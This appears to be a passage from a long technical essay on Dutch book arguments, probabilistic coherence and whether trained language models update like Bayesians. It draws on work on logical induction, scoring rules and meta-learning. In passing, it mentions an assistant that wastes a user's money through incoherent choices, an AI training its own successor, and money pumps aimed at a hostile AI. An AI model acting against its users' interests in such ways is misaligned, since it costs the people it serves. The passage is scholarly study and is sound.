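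Copies of one model that run at the same time look even more like separate people. Suppose two copies start with the same credences but read different documents, and their credences in A move to 0.7 and 0.4. A bettor can buy a ticket on A from the second copy and sell it to the first for a guaranteed profit of 0.3, even if both copies conditionalized perfectly. Rabinowicz tried to build a Dutch book against such a group, Bayesians who share priors and goals but receive different information and decide independently. The company that runs the copies can prevent the loss by letting them share what they have read, but not by retraining each copy to update better.

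The number of copies can also matter. Software might start a second session whenever the first attempt at a job fails, without telling either session which attempt it is. If each session buys a ticket on "the first attempt succeeds", the company running the software buys one ticket when that attempt succeeds and two when it fails. As in the Sleeping Beauty problem, the company can lose money even if all the sessions state the same credence.

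If two copies of a model receive identical text, different information can't explain a disagreement between them. Suppose one answers 0.7 and the other 0.4, perhaps because the model samples its answers at random. The company is then in effect posting two prices for the same ticket at the same time. A tester can check whether a disagreement comes from different information by giving both copies all the documents and asking again.

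## Check what a system with limited computation can satisfy

Giving every copy of a model the same documents removes one source of conflict among the model's credences, but they can still conflict because of logical relations that nobody has worked out. An agent that obeys the probability axioms must be logically omniscient, meaning certain of every logical truth, however hard it is to prove.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, give the example of the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it. A coherent agent must then be at least as sure of the claim as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, because no proposition can be less probable than one that implies it. A credence of about 0.1 is more sensible for someone who hasn't calculated the digit, but if they bet at that credence,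 a bettor who has calculated it can make a certain profit from a single bet. Garrabrant and colleagues, following the philosopher Ellery Eells, call de Finetti's standard implausibly strong, because anyone who lacks a logical fact that a bettor knows fails it.

### How hard coherence is to check

More processing power can't fully solve this problem. As Vineberg notes, no general procedure can decide whether a given sentence is a logical truth. *thoughts on logical dutch book arguments* concludes from this that no computer program can give every logical truth a probability of 1 and every contradiction a probability of 0.

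An agent can avoid that difficulty by having credences only about a finite list of statements, each built from simple yes-or-no facts. But 100 such facts can combine in about 10³⁰ ways, too many to check one by one. Georgakopoulos, Kavvadias and Papadimitriou (1988) proved in *Probabilistic Satisfiability* that deciding whether such credences are coherent is NP-complete, even if each statement involves at most two facts. This means coherence is easy to confirm given a suitable probability distribution, but a method that decided every case quickly would also give a quick way to solve many other problems for which nobody knows one.

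The proof uses a puzzle about colouring the points of a network, which can be restated as a problem about exams. Suppose a college must fit its exams into three time slots, and some pairs of exams share a student. An agent gives each exam a credence of 1/3 for each slot. It is also certain that no exam takes place twice and that no two exams with a student in common share a slot. Each credence looks reasonable on its own, but together they are coherent only if a timetable without clashes exists. If one exists, moving every exam to the next slot, and those in the last slot to the first, gives a second timetable, and doing so again gives a third. The agent can then give each timetable a credence of 1/3. If none exists, the agent's certainties contradict each other. Anyone who could always check coherence quickly could therefore also quickly find out whether a timetable without clashes exists.

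The bettor's task is just as hard. Georgakopoulos and colleagues rely on a standard theorem about linear inequalities: if no distribution fits the stated probabilities, each statement can be given a weight so that the total price is at least 1 and the total payout is never above 0. These weights describe a Dutch book if we treat them as numbers of tickets, with negative numbers for tickets sold. Even with a candidate book, the bettor must find the combination of facts that would make it pay the most, which is NP-complete too. So a system may be open to a sure loss that no actual bettor can find.

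Some cases are easy. Georgakopoulos and colleagues give a fast method that works when each statement involves at most two facts and the links between facts never form a loop. An agent can also be coherent with little computation by imagining one complete way the facts might be and giving every statement a credence of 1 or 0 to match. But it would almost certainly be wrong about something, and it would be ignoring its evidence. The difficulty is keeping credences coherent while making them reflect what the agent knows.

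### Bettors who can combine only a few propositions

Suppose an agent has a credence of 1/2 in each of three events, A, B and C, of which at most one can happen. A bettor sells it a ticket on each event at a price that matches its credence.

| The bettor sells | A or B happens | C happens | None happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tickets on A and B, for 1 | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Tickets on A, B and C, for 1.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | +1.5 |

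A bettor who may combine only two propositions can't guarantee a profit, because credences of 1/2 in A and 1/2 in B are coherent if C has probability 0. If the bettor may combine all three, they can guarantee a profit of at least 0.5. The arbitrage profit, the largest gain per unit staked that a bettor can guarantee, is then 0.5 / 3 = 1/6.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) turns this into a general scale. A bounded trader at level k may use at most k propositions at a time, linked by a known rule of inference. The paper proves that the largest profit such a trader can guarantee equals the agent's worst violation of coherence within any one such group of propositions. To measure the violation in a group, one finds the coherent credences that keep the largest change to any single credence as small as possible. In the example, those are 1/3 for each event, and each credence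 has to move by 1/6, so the violation is 1/6.

The guaranteed profit never falls as k rises, and it reaches its maximum when the trader may combine every proposition. For any fixed k, a computer can check all the groups in polynomial time, which grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of propositions, but checking full coherence is NP-complete. Dragonevskiy infers that any limited system can be coherent only up to some level. The underlying mathematics was already known, as Dragonevskiy says, but the link between each level of partial coherence and a class of bettors is new.

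Unless a bettor can combine all the propositions, failing to find a Dutch book doesn't guarantee that an agent is fully coherent. If an agent has a credence of 1/10 in each of eleven mutually exclusive events, a bettor who can combine only ten of them can't guarantee a profit, but one who can combine all eleven can guarantee a profit of 0.1. The number of combinations also grows quickly. A thousand propositions form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million triples, although only those linked by a rule need checking. A tester who reports that a model resisted every Dutch book should therefore say how many propositions the bettor could combine.

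### Prices that no fast trader can exploit for ever

Eells and another philosopher, Ian Hacking, both called for a weaker condition than de Finetti's, which a limited reasoner could meet. Garrabrant and four colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley proposed one in *Logical Induction* (2016). They describe reasoning as a market that runs for an unlimited number of days:

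1. Each day, a theorem prover adds to a list of statements that it has derived from fixed axioms.
2. The reasoner posts its credences as prices for tickets on statements.
3. Traders, which are computer programs, see the prices and place orders. Only those that work in polynomial time count, measured against the number of days so far.
4. Each trader's cash and tickets have a range of possible values, one for every way the statements could be true or false that is consistent with the list so far.

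A trader exploits the reasoner if the possible value of the trader's holdings can rise without limit but can't fall without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader exploits it.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this condition. For any one trader, the program can find prices at which that trader places no orders. It merges the traders into a single "supertrader", adding more of them each day, and posts prices at which the supertrader doesn't trade.

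The condition is much weaker than a ban on Dutch books, because it permits any finite loss. A logical inductor may price three mutually exclusive events at 1/2 each today and lose 0.5. But it can't keep doing this every day with new sets of events that the theorem prover has already shown to be mutually exclusive, because a simple trader could then make 0.5 a day forever.

The price a logical inductor assigns to each statement converges, and the limiting prices obey the probability axioms, but the prices on any particular day may not. The inductor can still learn a pattern before it has the proofs. If a fast program produces a series of theorems, the price of the nth theorem on day n approaches 1, even if the theorem prover won't reach that theorem until much later. For claims that the nth digit of π is a 7, the price should approach 0.1, unless some fast method can predict the digits. These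 results don't establish how soon any of this will happen. Garrabrant and colleagues acknowledge that the known bounds on the speed are poor and that their program uses its resources inefficiently. Their theorem shows that a computer could meet the standard, but it gives no reason to think that training a neural network will produce a system that does.

### Changing one's mind without new evidence

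A logical inductor can revise its credences when the theorem prover proves something, or simply because it has had another day to calculate. Conditionalization can't describe these changes. A coherent agent already has a credence of 1 in any theorem E, so learning E changes nothing:

P(A given E) = P(A and E) / P(E) = P(A) / 1 = P(A).

Hacking raised this problem in "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability" (1967). People learn by thinking as well as by observing, and a theory in which they are certain of every theorem from the start can't represent learning by thinking. He proposed relaxing the axioms until a person has worked out the relevant implication. Someone who hasn't noticed that A implies B may then have a lower credence in B than in A. Garrabrant and colleagues object that this doesn't settle what the credences should be before the implication is proved, which their market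 is meant to do.

Abram Demski, a researcher on logical uncertainty, defends a more general view in the essay *Radical Probabilism*. The name comes from Richard Jeffrey, who held that an agent can rationally change its beliefs without learning any proposition for certain. Demski accepts that an agent that knows how it will update should keep its conditional credences fixed, as Lewis's Dutch book argument requires. But someone about to read a convincing proof of a surprising theorem may have no idea what they will conclude. Even if their response follows a rule, they can't find out what the rule will produce without working through the proof.

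This doesn't mean that anything goes. Demski uses Dutch books to support other requirements, including the martingale property, which is the condition that the expected value of a later prediction equals the present prediction. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.6 in A but expects its credence next week to average 0.7. A bettor makes four trades:

- The bettor buys a ticket on A from the agent for 0.6.
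- The bettor sells the agent, for 0.7, a promise to pay whatever its credence in A turns out to be next week. Call that credence r.
- Next week, the bettor sells the ticket on A back to the agent for r.
- The bettor then pays r on the promise.

The two payments of r cancel, leaving the bettor with 0.1. The bettor needs to know only what the agent expects on average, not how it will update. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors have an approximate form of this property, which becomes exact in the limit.

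Reflection, though, is too strong for an agent that can reason about itself. Let S be the sentence "My credence in S tomorrow will be below 0.8". If the agent's credence in S tomorrow will be 0.9, then S is false. So its credence in S today, given that its credence tomorrow will be 0.9, should be 0, but Reflection requires it to be 0.9.

Demski also requires credences to settle eventually, which conditionalizing doesn't ensure. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin lands heads either 2/3 or 1/3 of the time and considers the two equally likely, but the coin is actually fair. Whenever heads and tails are level, its credence in the bias towards heads is 1/2, and whenever heads lead by one it is 2/3. With a fair coin both situations keep recurring, so a bettor can repeatedly buy tickets on that bias from the agent at 1/2 and sell them back at 2/3. Skyrms's converse theorem doesn't exclude this,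 because the bettor's profit depends on the coin being fair, a possibility the agent has ruled out. Giving the fair coin some credence from the start would fix this example, but Demski replies that no agent can list every possibility in a world bigger than itself.

An agent that can't predict its own conclusions is safe from Lewis's bettor only if the bettor can't predict them either. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.5 in a mathematical claim and will move to 0.9 after an hour's calculation. Someone who runs a copy on a faster computer can buy a ticket on the claim from the model for 0.5 now and sell it back for 0.9 later. The model loses because the bettor finished the same calculation sooner, so I don't think the loss shows a fault in how the model updates. Likewise, if a model answers 0.1 immediately and 1 after writing out its working, a tester shouldn't count the change as a failure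 to follow Bayes' rule. The tester can compare answers fairly only if the model had the same opportunity to calculate each time.

### When a partial repair helps

Glauber De Bona and Julia Staffel have studied what a limited agent gains by becoming more coherent without becoming fully so. One measure of accuracy they consider is the Brier score, a penalty equal to the sum of the squared gaps between the agent's credences and the truth (1 for true, 0 for false). In *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value*, Konek summarizes Staffel's main argument that an incoherent agent can always move towards coherence in a way that improves its accuracy whatever the facts are and reduces the loss a bettor can guarantee. In the three-event example, the agent can lower each credence from 1/2 towards 1/3. At 1/3, its penalty falls from 0.75 to 0.67 if one event happens and to 0.33 if none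 happens.

Finding the nearest coherent credences is at least as hard as checking coherence, because an agent that found them could compare them with its current credences. Dragonevskiy therefore proves a more limited result. If an agent moves to the nearest credences that satisfy the constraints at one level, its Brier score improves in every possible case, even though it may still break constraints at higher levels.

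The direction of a repair matters because fixing one inconsistency can create another. Suppose an agent has a credence of 0.5 in A, 0.5 in not-A and 0.4 in "A or B". Since A implies "A or B", its credence in "A or B" should be at least as high as its credence in A. The agent could lower its credence in A to 0.4 or move both credences to 0.45, but then its credences in A and not-A would no longer sum to 1.

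| | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if only B is true | Penalty if neither is true | Sure loss on two tickets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.66 | 0.10 |
| Lower A to 0.4 | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.10 |
| Move both to 0.45 | 0.855 | 0.755 | 0.655 | 0.05 |

Lowering the credence in A fixes the conflict with "A or B", but the credences in A and not-A then sum to 0.9 instead of 1. The sure loss stays the same, and the agent is less accurate if A is true. Changing the credences in both A and "A or B" also moves that sum away from 1, but it halves the sure loss and improves accuracy in every case.

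An agent can also become less exploitable while making worse decisions. In Konek's example, Joshua knows that a coin has a 0.2 chance of landing heads, but has a credence of 0.2 in heads and 0.2 in tails. The nearest coherent credences are 0.5 and 0.5. Suppose he must choose between two options. The first pays him 3 on heads and 4 on tails, and the second loses him 1 on heads and pays him 6 on tails. With a credence of 0.2 in heads he picks the second, which is worth 4.6 on average given the true chances. Once his credence in heads rises above 1/3 he picks the first, which is worth only 3.8. He would do better to leave heads at 0.2 and raise tails to 0.8, because his evidence shows that his credence in tails is the wrong one.

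Konek shows that partial coherence can still have value. If the measures of accuracy and of usefulness for decisions are similar enough, some way of moving towards coherence is guaranteed to improve both. But how easily a bettor can exploit an agent is a poor measure of how good its decisions are.

Incoherence is also a problem for the prediction that a system will update by Bayes' rule. If an agent has a credence of 0.4 in E but 0.5 in "A and E", the usual formula gives A a credence of 0.5 / 0.4 = 1.25 after the agent learns E, which isn't a probability. De Bona and Staffel point out in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021) that conditionalization isn't defined for incoherent starting credences. They extend Lewis's argument to give a standard for updating plans that also covers incoherent agents.

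### Stronger exploiters and the cost of calculation

Someone who thinks Dutch book arguments show that AI systems will become Bayesian can reply that limits on computation are temporary. A more capable system can check more of its credences for conflicts, and it will face more capable competitors, who will find the conflicts it misses. Competition would then keep pushing it up Dragonevskiy's levels.

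This is plausible for conflicts that cost little to find and would cause large losses if left alone, but checking also costs money. If it costs a thousandth of a cent to check one triple, checking all the triples among a thousand propositions costs about $1,660, which is worth spending only if it prevents larger losses. According to Konek, Staffel accepts that an agent may have better uses for the effort. The bettor also has to pay for its search, and has no reason to spend more than it expects to win. Faster computers make checking cheaper for both sides, but a more capable system will probably also have credences about more propositions, and the number of groups to check grows much faster than the number of propositions.

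The philosopher David Thorstad argues in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition* that limited agents often have to choose between accuracy and coherence. For example, an agent can judge which of two cities is larger by checking clues in order of reliability and stopping at the first on which the cities differ. This rule never leads to circular judgments about three cities, but a single misleading clue can make the answer wrong. Waiting until one city leads by two clues reduces that risk. However, Thorstad shows that with three cities and five clues, an agent using this second rule can judge A larger than B, B larger than C, and C larger than A. Agents that switch between several such rules can contradict themselves in further ways, although the variety helps them handle different problems. Thorstad claims only that the tradeoff is common, and supports this with examples instead of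 measurements. Still, his examples show that pressure towards accuracy doesn't always push a limited system towards coherence.

The balance of costs may be different for a model that runs as many identical copies. A bettor who finds one profitable conflict can use it against every copy that gives the same answers. If the search costs $1,000 and the conflict yields a cent per copy, the bettor would lose money betting against one copy but would take in $10,000 from a million. Developers can also spread their costs, since one correction protects every copy. But their job is harder, because they must find the conflict before a bettor does and correct it without creating another.

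## Check whether training punishes exploitable behaviour

Developers wouldn't have to find every conflict if training removed them. Whether it does depends on what training measures, and ordinary training doesn't include a bookmaker who offers the model bets that exploit its conflicts. A language model first learns to predict text. It reads a passage and gives a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, then receives a penalty based on how much probability it gave the token that did. Most models then go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for good results.

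### A penalty that favours honest probabilities

The penalty for predicting text is log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to what happened. With natural logarithms, a probability of 0.8 for the right token costs 0.22, and a probability of 0.2 costs 1.61. Log loss is a proper scoring rule, a penalty on stated probabilities whose expected value is lowest when the forecaster states its actual credences. A forecaster with a credence of 0.8 in rain that states 0.8 expects a penalty of

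0.8 × 0.22 + 0.2 × 1.61 = 0.50.

Stating 0.9 would raise the expected penalty to 0.54, and stating 0.7 would raise it to 0.53.

Some natural penalties lack this property. In *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007) give the example of a penalty equal to the absolute difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 or 0). Somebody with a credence of 0.6 expects a penalty of 0.48 for stating 0.6 but only 0.47 for stating 0.65. Their expected penalty is lowest, at 0.40, if they state 1.

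Predd and colleagues prove that under any proper scoring rule, each incoherent set of credences has a coherent alternative with a lower total penalty in every possible case. Philosophers call this accuracy dominance, and no coherent set is dominated in this way. The agent with credences of 0.6 in A and 0.5 in not-A, for example, would reduce its log loss whether A is true or false by lowering each credence by 0.05.

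| Credences in A and not-A | Penalty if A is true | Penalty if A is false |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 and 0.5 | 1.204 | 1.609 |
| 0.55 and 0.45 | 1.196 | 1.597 |

The proof is easiest to picture with the Brier score, where the penalty is the squared distance between the agent's list of credences and the list of truth values. The coherent lists form a solid shape whose corners are the possible lists of truth values. An incoherent list lies outside the shape, and the shape's nearest point to it is closer to every corner than the incoherent list is. For other proper scores, the proof uses a generalized kind of distance.

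This argument doesn't depend on bets, but it adds up the penalties for separate propositions, which may remind the reader of the package principle. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) derives dominance under much weaker conditions than additivity.

Training penalizes a language model on every token, so accuracy dominance seems to fit. But the penalty depends on a single set of next-token probabilities, which the software forces to sum to 1, rather than on separate probabilities for A and not-A. Aswadi, Ma and Wei (2026), in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?*, note that a model's next-token probabilities determine a single probability distribution over whole texts. The model's prediction after any passage is that distribution conditional on the passage. So every such model is coherent about text and conditionalizes on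 text, even if its weights are random. Training determines which distribution the model has. None of this shows whether the model is also coherent about the propositions that the text expresses, which is what matters for Dutch books.

### Expected accuracy and conditionalization

Hilary Greaves and David Wallace published an accuracy argument for conditionalizing in 2006. As Pettigrew states their theorem, a conditionalizing rule has higher expected accuracy, calculated from the agent's present credences, than any rule that doesn't conditionalize, provided that each rule allows only one response to each piece of evidence.

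In the running case, the agent has a credence of 0.5 in E and 0.8 in A given E. If it plans to adopt a credence of x in A on learning E, the Brier penalty it expects in that event is

0.8 × (1 − x)² + 0.2 × x² = 0.16 + (x − 0.8)².

The penalty is lowest at x = 0.8, the credence that conditionalization requires. Planning to move to 0.6 adds 0.04 to the penalty if E is true, or 0.02 on average. Moving at random to 0.7 or 0.9 protects the agent from Lewis's bettor but still adds 0.01 if E is true.

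A bettor's guaranteed profit is proportional to the error in the agent's plan, while the extra Brier penalty is proportional to the square of that error. If the agent planned to move to 0.78, a bettor could take 0.01 from it on each set of tickets, but its expected penalty would rise by only 0.0002. Training on accuracy may therefore leave small errors that a bettor could exploit.

Greaves and Wallace measure expected accuracy by the agent's own credences. An agent that starts with foolish credences will expect to do well by conditionalizing and will then do badly. Training measures accuracy on actual text, so it can also correct the starting credences. The best starting credences match the mixture of sources that produced the training data.

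### Why training on many tasks gives Bayesian predictions

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what follows when developers train one predictor on sequences from many different sources. The predictor doesn't know which source produced the sequence in front of it. Averaged over the sources, its log loss is lowest if it gives each sequence the probability

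P(sequence) = the sum, over every source s, of P(s) × P(sequence given s).

Here P(s) is the share of training sequences that come from source s. A predictor with these probabilities starts by weighting each source by its share, then updates the weights by Bayes' rule as the sequence continues.

Suppose half the sequences come from a coin that lands heads 80% of the time and half from a coin that lands heads 20% of the time. Among 1,000 sequences, these numbers begin with heads:

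| | Begin with heads | Begin with two heads |
|---|---|---|
| 500 from the 80% coin | 400 | 320 |
| 500 from the 20% coin | 100 | 20 |
| Total | 500 | 340 |

After one head, the best prediction for another is 340 / 500 = 0.68. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. One head raises the credence in the 80% coin from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability of another head is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. The network can match the results of Bayesian updating by learning the frequencies in the data, without being told that there are two coins.

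The derivation assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor and that training finds it. Ortega and colleagues also assume that any new sequence comes from a source in the training mixture.

*Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested the idea on small recurrent networks, which carry a memory from one step to the next. It used ten prediction tasks and four gambling tasks with two slot machines, all simple enough to have a known Bayesian solution. After training, the networks' behaviour was almost indistinguishable from that solution. Networks trained on tasks lasting 20 steps also handled tasks lasting 30.

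### Matching a Bayesian's outputs without the same posterior

A posterior is the set of credences held after seeing evidence. A system can make the same predictions as a Bayesian without holding the Bayesian's posterior. Suppose one observer is sure that a coin is fair, and another thinks it equally likely to have two heads or two tails. Both predict heads with probability 0.5. If the coin lands heads, the first will still give heads a probability of 0.5 on the next toss, while the second will give it 1. A tester who compares only their first predictions can't tell the two observers apart.

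Mikulik and colleagues compared the networks' internal states with those of the Bayesian solution. They trained one extra network to translate the Bayesian solution's internal record, such as its counts of wins and losses, into the original network's memory, and another to translate back. The translated states produced similar outputs, which suggests that the two systems perform similar computations. But untrained networks often matched the Bayesian record about as closely as trained ones, so a close match between states is weak evidence by itself.

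Aswadi and colleagues look for the posterior without examining the network's internals. They have a model continue a sequence many times and record a statistic, such as the share of heads, for each completed sequence. For the first observer above, every long continuation would be about half heads, while for the second, each would be all heads or all tails. In one test, they trained a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, on flips of coins with every bias equally likely. After the model was shown 5 ones and 27 zeros, the spread of its continuations closely matched the correct posterior. With no prompt, the spread matched the prior used in training.

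Aswadi and colleagues also tested models trained on a fixed set of tasks drawn from a larger population. The models' priors matched the training set when it contained few tasks, but with many tasks the models behaved as if any task in the population might come up, even though sticking to the training set would have given a lower log loss. At intermediate numbers, a model's prior moved first towards the population and later back towards the training set as training continued. So the prior a model ends up with can depend on when its developers stop training. On one prompt unlike the training data, a model's apparent posterior matched neither reference. The researchers don't know whether the mismatch came from the model or their method, or whether the method works on large language models.

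Other researchers test the same distinction. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) uses tasks with a known posterior and too many hypotheses to memorize, because with ordinary text nobody can check whether a model is doing a Bayesian calculation or using a rule of thumb. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) compares transformers with the exact Bayesian predictor on the same passages, and tests whether the Bayesian calculation also predicts how the transformers respond to controlled changes. *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes* (2026) reports an internal mechanism for tracking evidence that works the same way across contexts. These results support the view that transformers can learn Bayesian updating when the training data reward it. But the tasks are much simpler than ordinary text, and the researchers chose them because the right answer is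 known.

### Good average scores and rare situations

Real training only comes close to the lowest possible log loss. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) shows that a small remaining gap causes only a small additional prediction error on average, when each source is weighted by its share of the training data. On a single rare source, however, the additional error can be as large as the gap divided by that source's share, up to a constant factor.

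To see how, suppose that one sequence in a million starts with a certain opening, and somebody replaces a model's next 10,000 predictions after that opening with coin flips. Each replacement costs at most 1 bit (log loss in base 2) when it occurs. The average cost per sequence is therefore at most

10,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.01 bits.

Developers would hardly notice this in the model's average score, but somebody who always uses that opening will get 10,000 worthless predictions in a row.

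This matters for Dutch books because the bettor chooses the subject. Ordinary text seldom contains prices for three linked propositions side by side, so training may barely penalise a model for pricing them inconsistently. Li and Teng also show that the additional error stays limited if no source becomes much more common after training than it was before. This gives developers a reason to add examples of rare but important situations to the training data, but doing so can't protect a model from a bettor who searches for situations the developers left out.

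### One claim and two kinds of author

So far, the trouble has come from imperfect training. Dragonevskiy proves that perfect training can also produce an exploitable model. Suppose two authors write equal amounts of text. The first always asserts a certain claim, and the second always denies it. The first writes formally 80% of the time, and the second writes casually 80% of the time. With 500 texts from each, the training data look like this:

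| | Asserts the claim | Denies the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Formal texts | 400 | 100 |
| Casual texts | 100 | 400 |

The predictor with the lowest possible log loss gives the claim a probability of 0.8 in a formal text and 0.2 in a casual one. A bettor asks for its price in both styles, buys a ticket from it at 0.2 and sells it another at 0.8. The payouts cancel, so the bettor keeps 0.6, or 0.3 per ticket, whether or not the claim is true. In general, if ρ is the strength of the link between style and author, the prices are (1 + ρ) / 2 and (1 − ρ) / 2, which differ by ρ (0.6 in this example).

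The predictor's credences are coherent within each style and conflict only between styles. Log loss scores each answer separately, so it doesn't penalise the conflict. More data or a bigger network won't remove it, because the predictor is already ideal. The obvious repair, giving the claim 0.5 in both styles, would protect the model from this bettor but raise its average log loss on these texts from 0.50 to 0.69.

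In the training data, a formal text is more likely to assert the claim, so setting different prices for formal and informal wordings is right for predicting text. Dragonevskiy accepts this, but argues that those prices are wrong for answering questions, because people who use a deployed model choose their own wording, and whether they write formally has no bearing on whether the claim is true. He therefore requires equal prices only for versions of a question that the model's operator has declared to mean the same thing.

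That is a good answer for formal and casual wording, or for the same question in two languages, but it leaves the operator with some hard cases because wording can carry information about what the questioner means. The predictor has updated perfectly on who is writing. The error comes from reading its 0.8 as a credence in the claim, when it is a credence that this kind of author will assert the claim. Training can therefore produce a system that is an excellent Bayesian about text but can still be Dutch-booked on claims about the world. To prevent this, developers need a training signal that compares answers across wordings, which Dragonevskiy also proposes.

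### Predicting an answer and estimating a probability

The philosopher Simon Goldstein, in *LLMs Can Never Be Ideally Rational*, finds a related problem that arises even without a change of style. When somebody asks a language model how likely A is, the model calculates which answer is likely to come next, which is a different task from estimating the probability of A.

In his example, A and B can't both be true, and a model's probabilities for its possible answers reflect three views about how likely each is, weighted 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

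| | A | B | A or B |
|---|---|---|---|
| First view (0.4) | 30% | 40% | 70% |
| Second view (0.3) | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Third view (0.3) | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| The likeliest answer | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| The weighted average | 21% | 25% | 46% |

Each view is coherent. If the model always gives the likeliest answer, it follows the first view on A and on B, but on "A or B" the other two views give the same answer and together outweigh the first. Goldstein asks the model to price tickets that pay 100 dollars. It buys the tickets on A and on B for 70 dollars in total, sells the ticket on "A or B" for 30, and loses 40 dollars whatever happens. If the model instead picks answers at random according to their probabilities, it also contradicts itself between occasions. A Bayesian with the same uncertainty would give the weighted averages of the views' probabilities, which are coherent.

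Goldstein concludes that the architecture of language models guarantees incoherent answers. His argument applies only if the model is uncertain about which number comes next, and mainly when each question is asked in a fresh session. He accepts that a model that sees its earlier answers of 30% and 40% could go on to say 70%. He also considers a model that has worked out the average internally and is nearly certain that the next words are "21%". He thinks training makes this unlikely because text about probabilities varies as much as other text and developers often penalize extreme predictions.

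This last reply is the weakest part of the argument, because it considers only training on other people's text. Developers can also train a model on its own forecasts, penalizing each stated number by a proper scoring rule once the outcome is known. If we calculate the expected Brier penalty using the weighted averages of 21%, 25% and 46%, the model's answers of 30%, 40% and 30% have a total penalty about 0.06 higher than the averages themselves would. This training would push the model towards the averages, even though it still produces one token at a time. Goldstein has shown that predicting text well doesn't by itself make a model's stated probabilities coherent, but this doesn't guarantee that they will never be coherent.

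He makes a parallel argument about preferences. Suppose a model assigns probability 0.4 to the ranking A > B > C, and 0.2 each to B > C > A, C > A > B, and C > B > A. In separate sessions, it will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each with probability 0.6. Its answers work like votes among the speakers it might be imitating, and majority preferences can form a cycle even when each voter's ranking is consistent.

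### What reinforcement learning rewards

Reinforcement learning can reward a model for stating accurate probabilities, but it can also reward inaccurate ones. For example, if exactly one of three equally likely events will happen, and the reward for each forecast falls in proportion to the absolute difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the model maximizes its expected reward by giving each event a probability of 0. If the model sold tickets at those prices, each paying 1 if its event happens, a bettor could take all three for nothing and be certain to collect 1. Training would then create the Dutch book, and a model that learned its task perfectly would be the most exploitable.

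Developers can also deliberately train agents to depart from Bayesian behaviour. According to *Beyond Bayes-optimality* (2022), agents trained on many tasks normally learn to maximize average reward and to treat unfamiliar situations as if they knew the odds. The paper's modified training procedure made agents sensitive to risk and to unknown odds, like the people who prefer yellow in the urn puzzle.

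When the reward doesn't depend on stated probabilities, incoherence matters only if it leads to worse results. *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, by the philosopher Adam Bales (2023), examines the claim that it usually will. The claim is that developers, competition and AI tools will all work to make advanced systems more capable, and that being exploitable makes a system less capable. Bales writes about preferences and assumes the system has credences, but most of his points also apply to incoherent credences.

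He accepts that this work will probably make systems less exploitable, but he doubts that it will remove the problem, partly because successful organizations tolerate it. Company boards face strong commercial pressure, yet many decide by majority vote and so can prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Either boards are not exploited much in this way, or voting has benefits that outweigh the harm.

The benefits of being unexploitable are also smaller than they look. An opponent can exploit a weakness only if they know about it, want to use it and are able to. If an AI has inconsistent preferences about owning a rare mineral, for instance, only somebody with access to the mineral can exploit them. A system with perfectly coherent preferences can still lose to fraud, threats or an investor who knows more, so an opponent who can't exploit incoherence can often use another method. Losses can also arise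 without an opponent, but these give an agent a reason to fix only the weaknesses that ordinary events are likely to expose.

Coherence has drawbacks too. Effort spent on it could instead improve the system's knowledge of the stock market, which may prevent larger losses. Bales also points out that coherence requires computation, and describes a less obvious drawback for an AI that trains its own successor. If the AI prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a coherent successor must drop one of these preferences. The successor might then pay to swap C for A, which the first AI would see as paying for a worse outcome.

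Bales therefore makes a weaker claim, that advanced systems will be pushed towards behaviour that avoids exploitation, mostly in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk. He suggests that, for current methods, these are situations similar to those in training. This fits what Li and Teng prove about prediction, since in both cases the pressure is strongest where training has the most examples.

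Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that even this weaker pressure matters, because incoherence only has to make some outcomes less likely, and no theorem has to rule out incoherent systems. She describes an assistant that buys its user a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to one with morning classes for $7, and then accepts $1 off for using the gym only in the evenings. The user now pays $6 for a more limited membership than the original $5 one. This can happen without anyone planning it, and everyone involved who prefers money to nothing has a reason to change the assistant.

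Grace lists three ways such losses could have an effect: the agent may reform itself, the process that produces it may favour more coherent versions, or coherent agents may win in competition. She works through only the first and expects the others to be similar. But the second matters most for a model whose weights change only in training, and its strength depends on how often the losses show up in the reward. If a sequence like the gym offers appeared in one training task in a thousand, it would reduce the average result by a tenth of a cent, and the developers might never notice. Grace suggests that such forces can be weak, since humans have faced them for hundreds of thousands of years and are still incoherent in well-known ways.

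One can estimate the pressure on a particular system by looking for training tasks where inconsistent prices would lower the reward. A model that trains by trading against capable rivals meets many such tasks. A model that trains on programming problems may meet few, even if testers try to talk it into breaking its rules, because they are exploiting a different weakness. Goldstein suggests that people could use money pumps to take resources away from a hostile AI. Doing this regularly would create the pressure that training had lacked, because developers or the systems themselves would have a reason to remove the inconsistency.

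## Measure incoherence in a model's stated probabilities

Whatever training rewards, a tester can find out how exploitable a model's answers are by playing the bettor. Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, use a method that doesn't require knowing how any event turns out:

1. Choose events whose logical relations are certain, such as several ranges for tomorrow's share price and combinations of those ranges.
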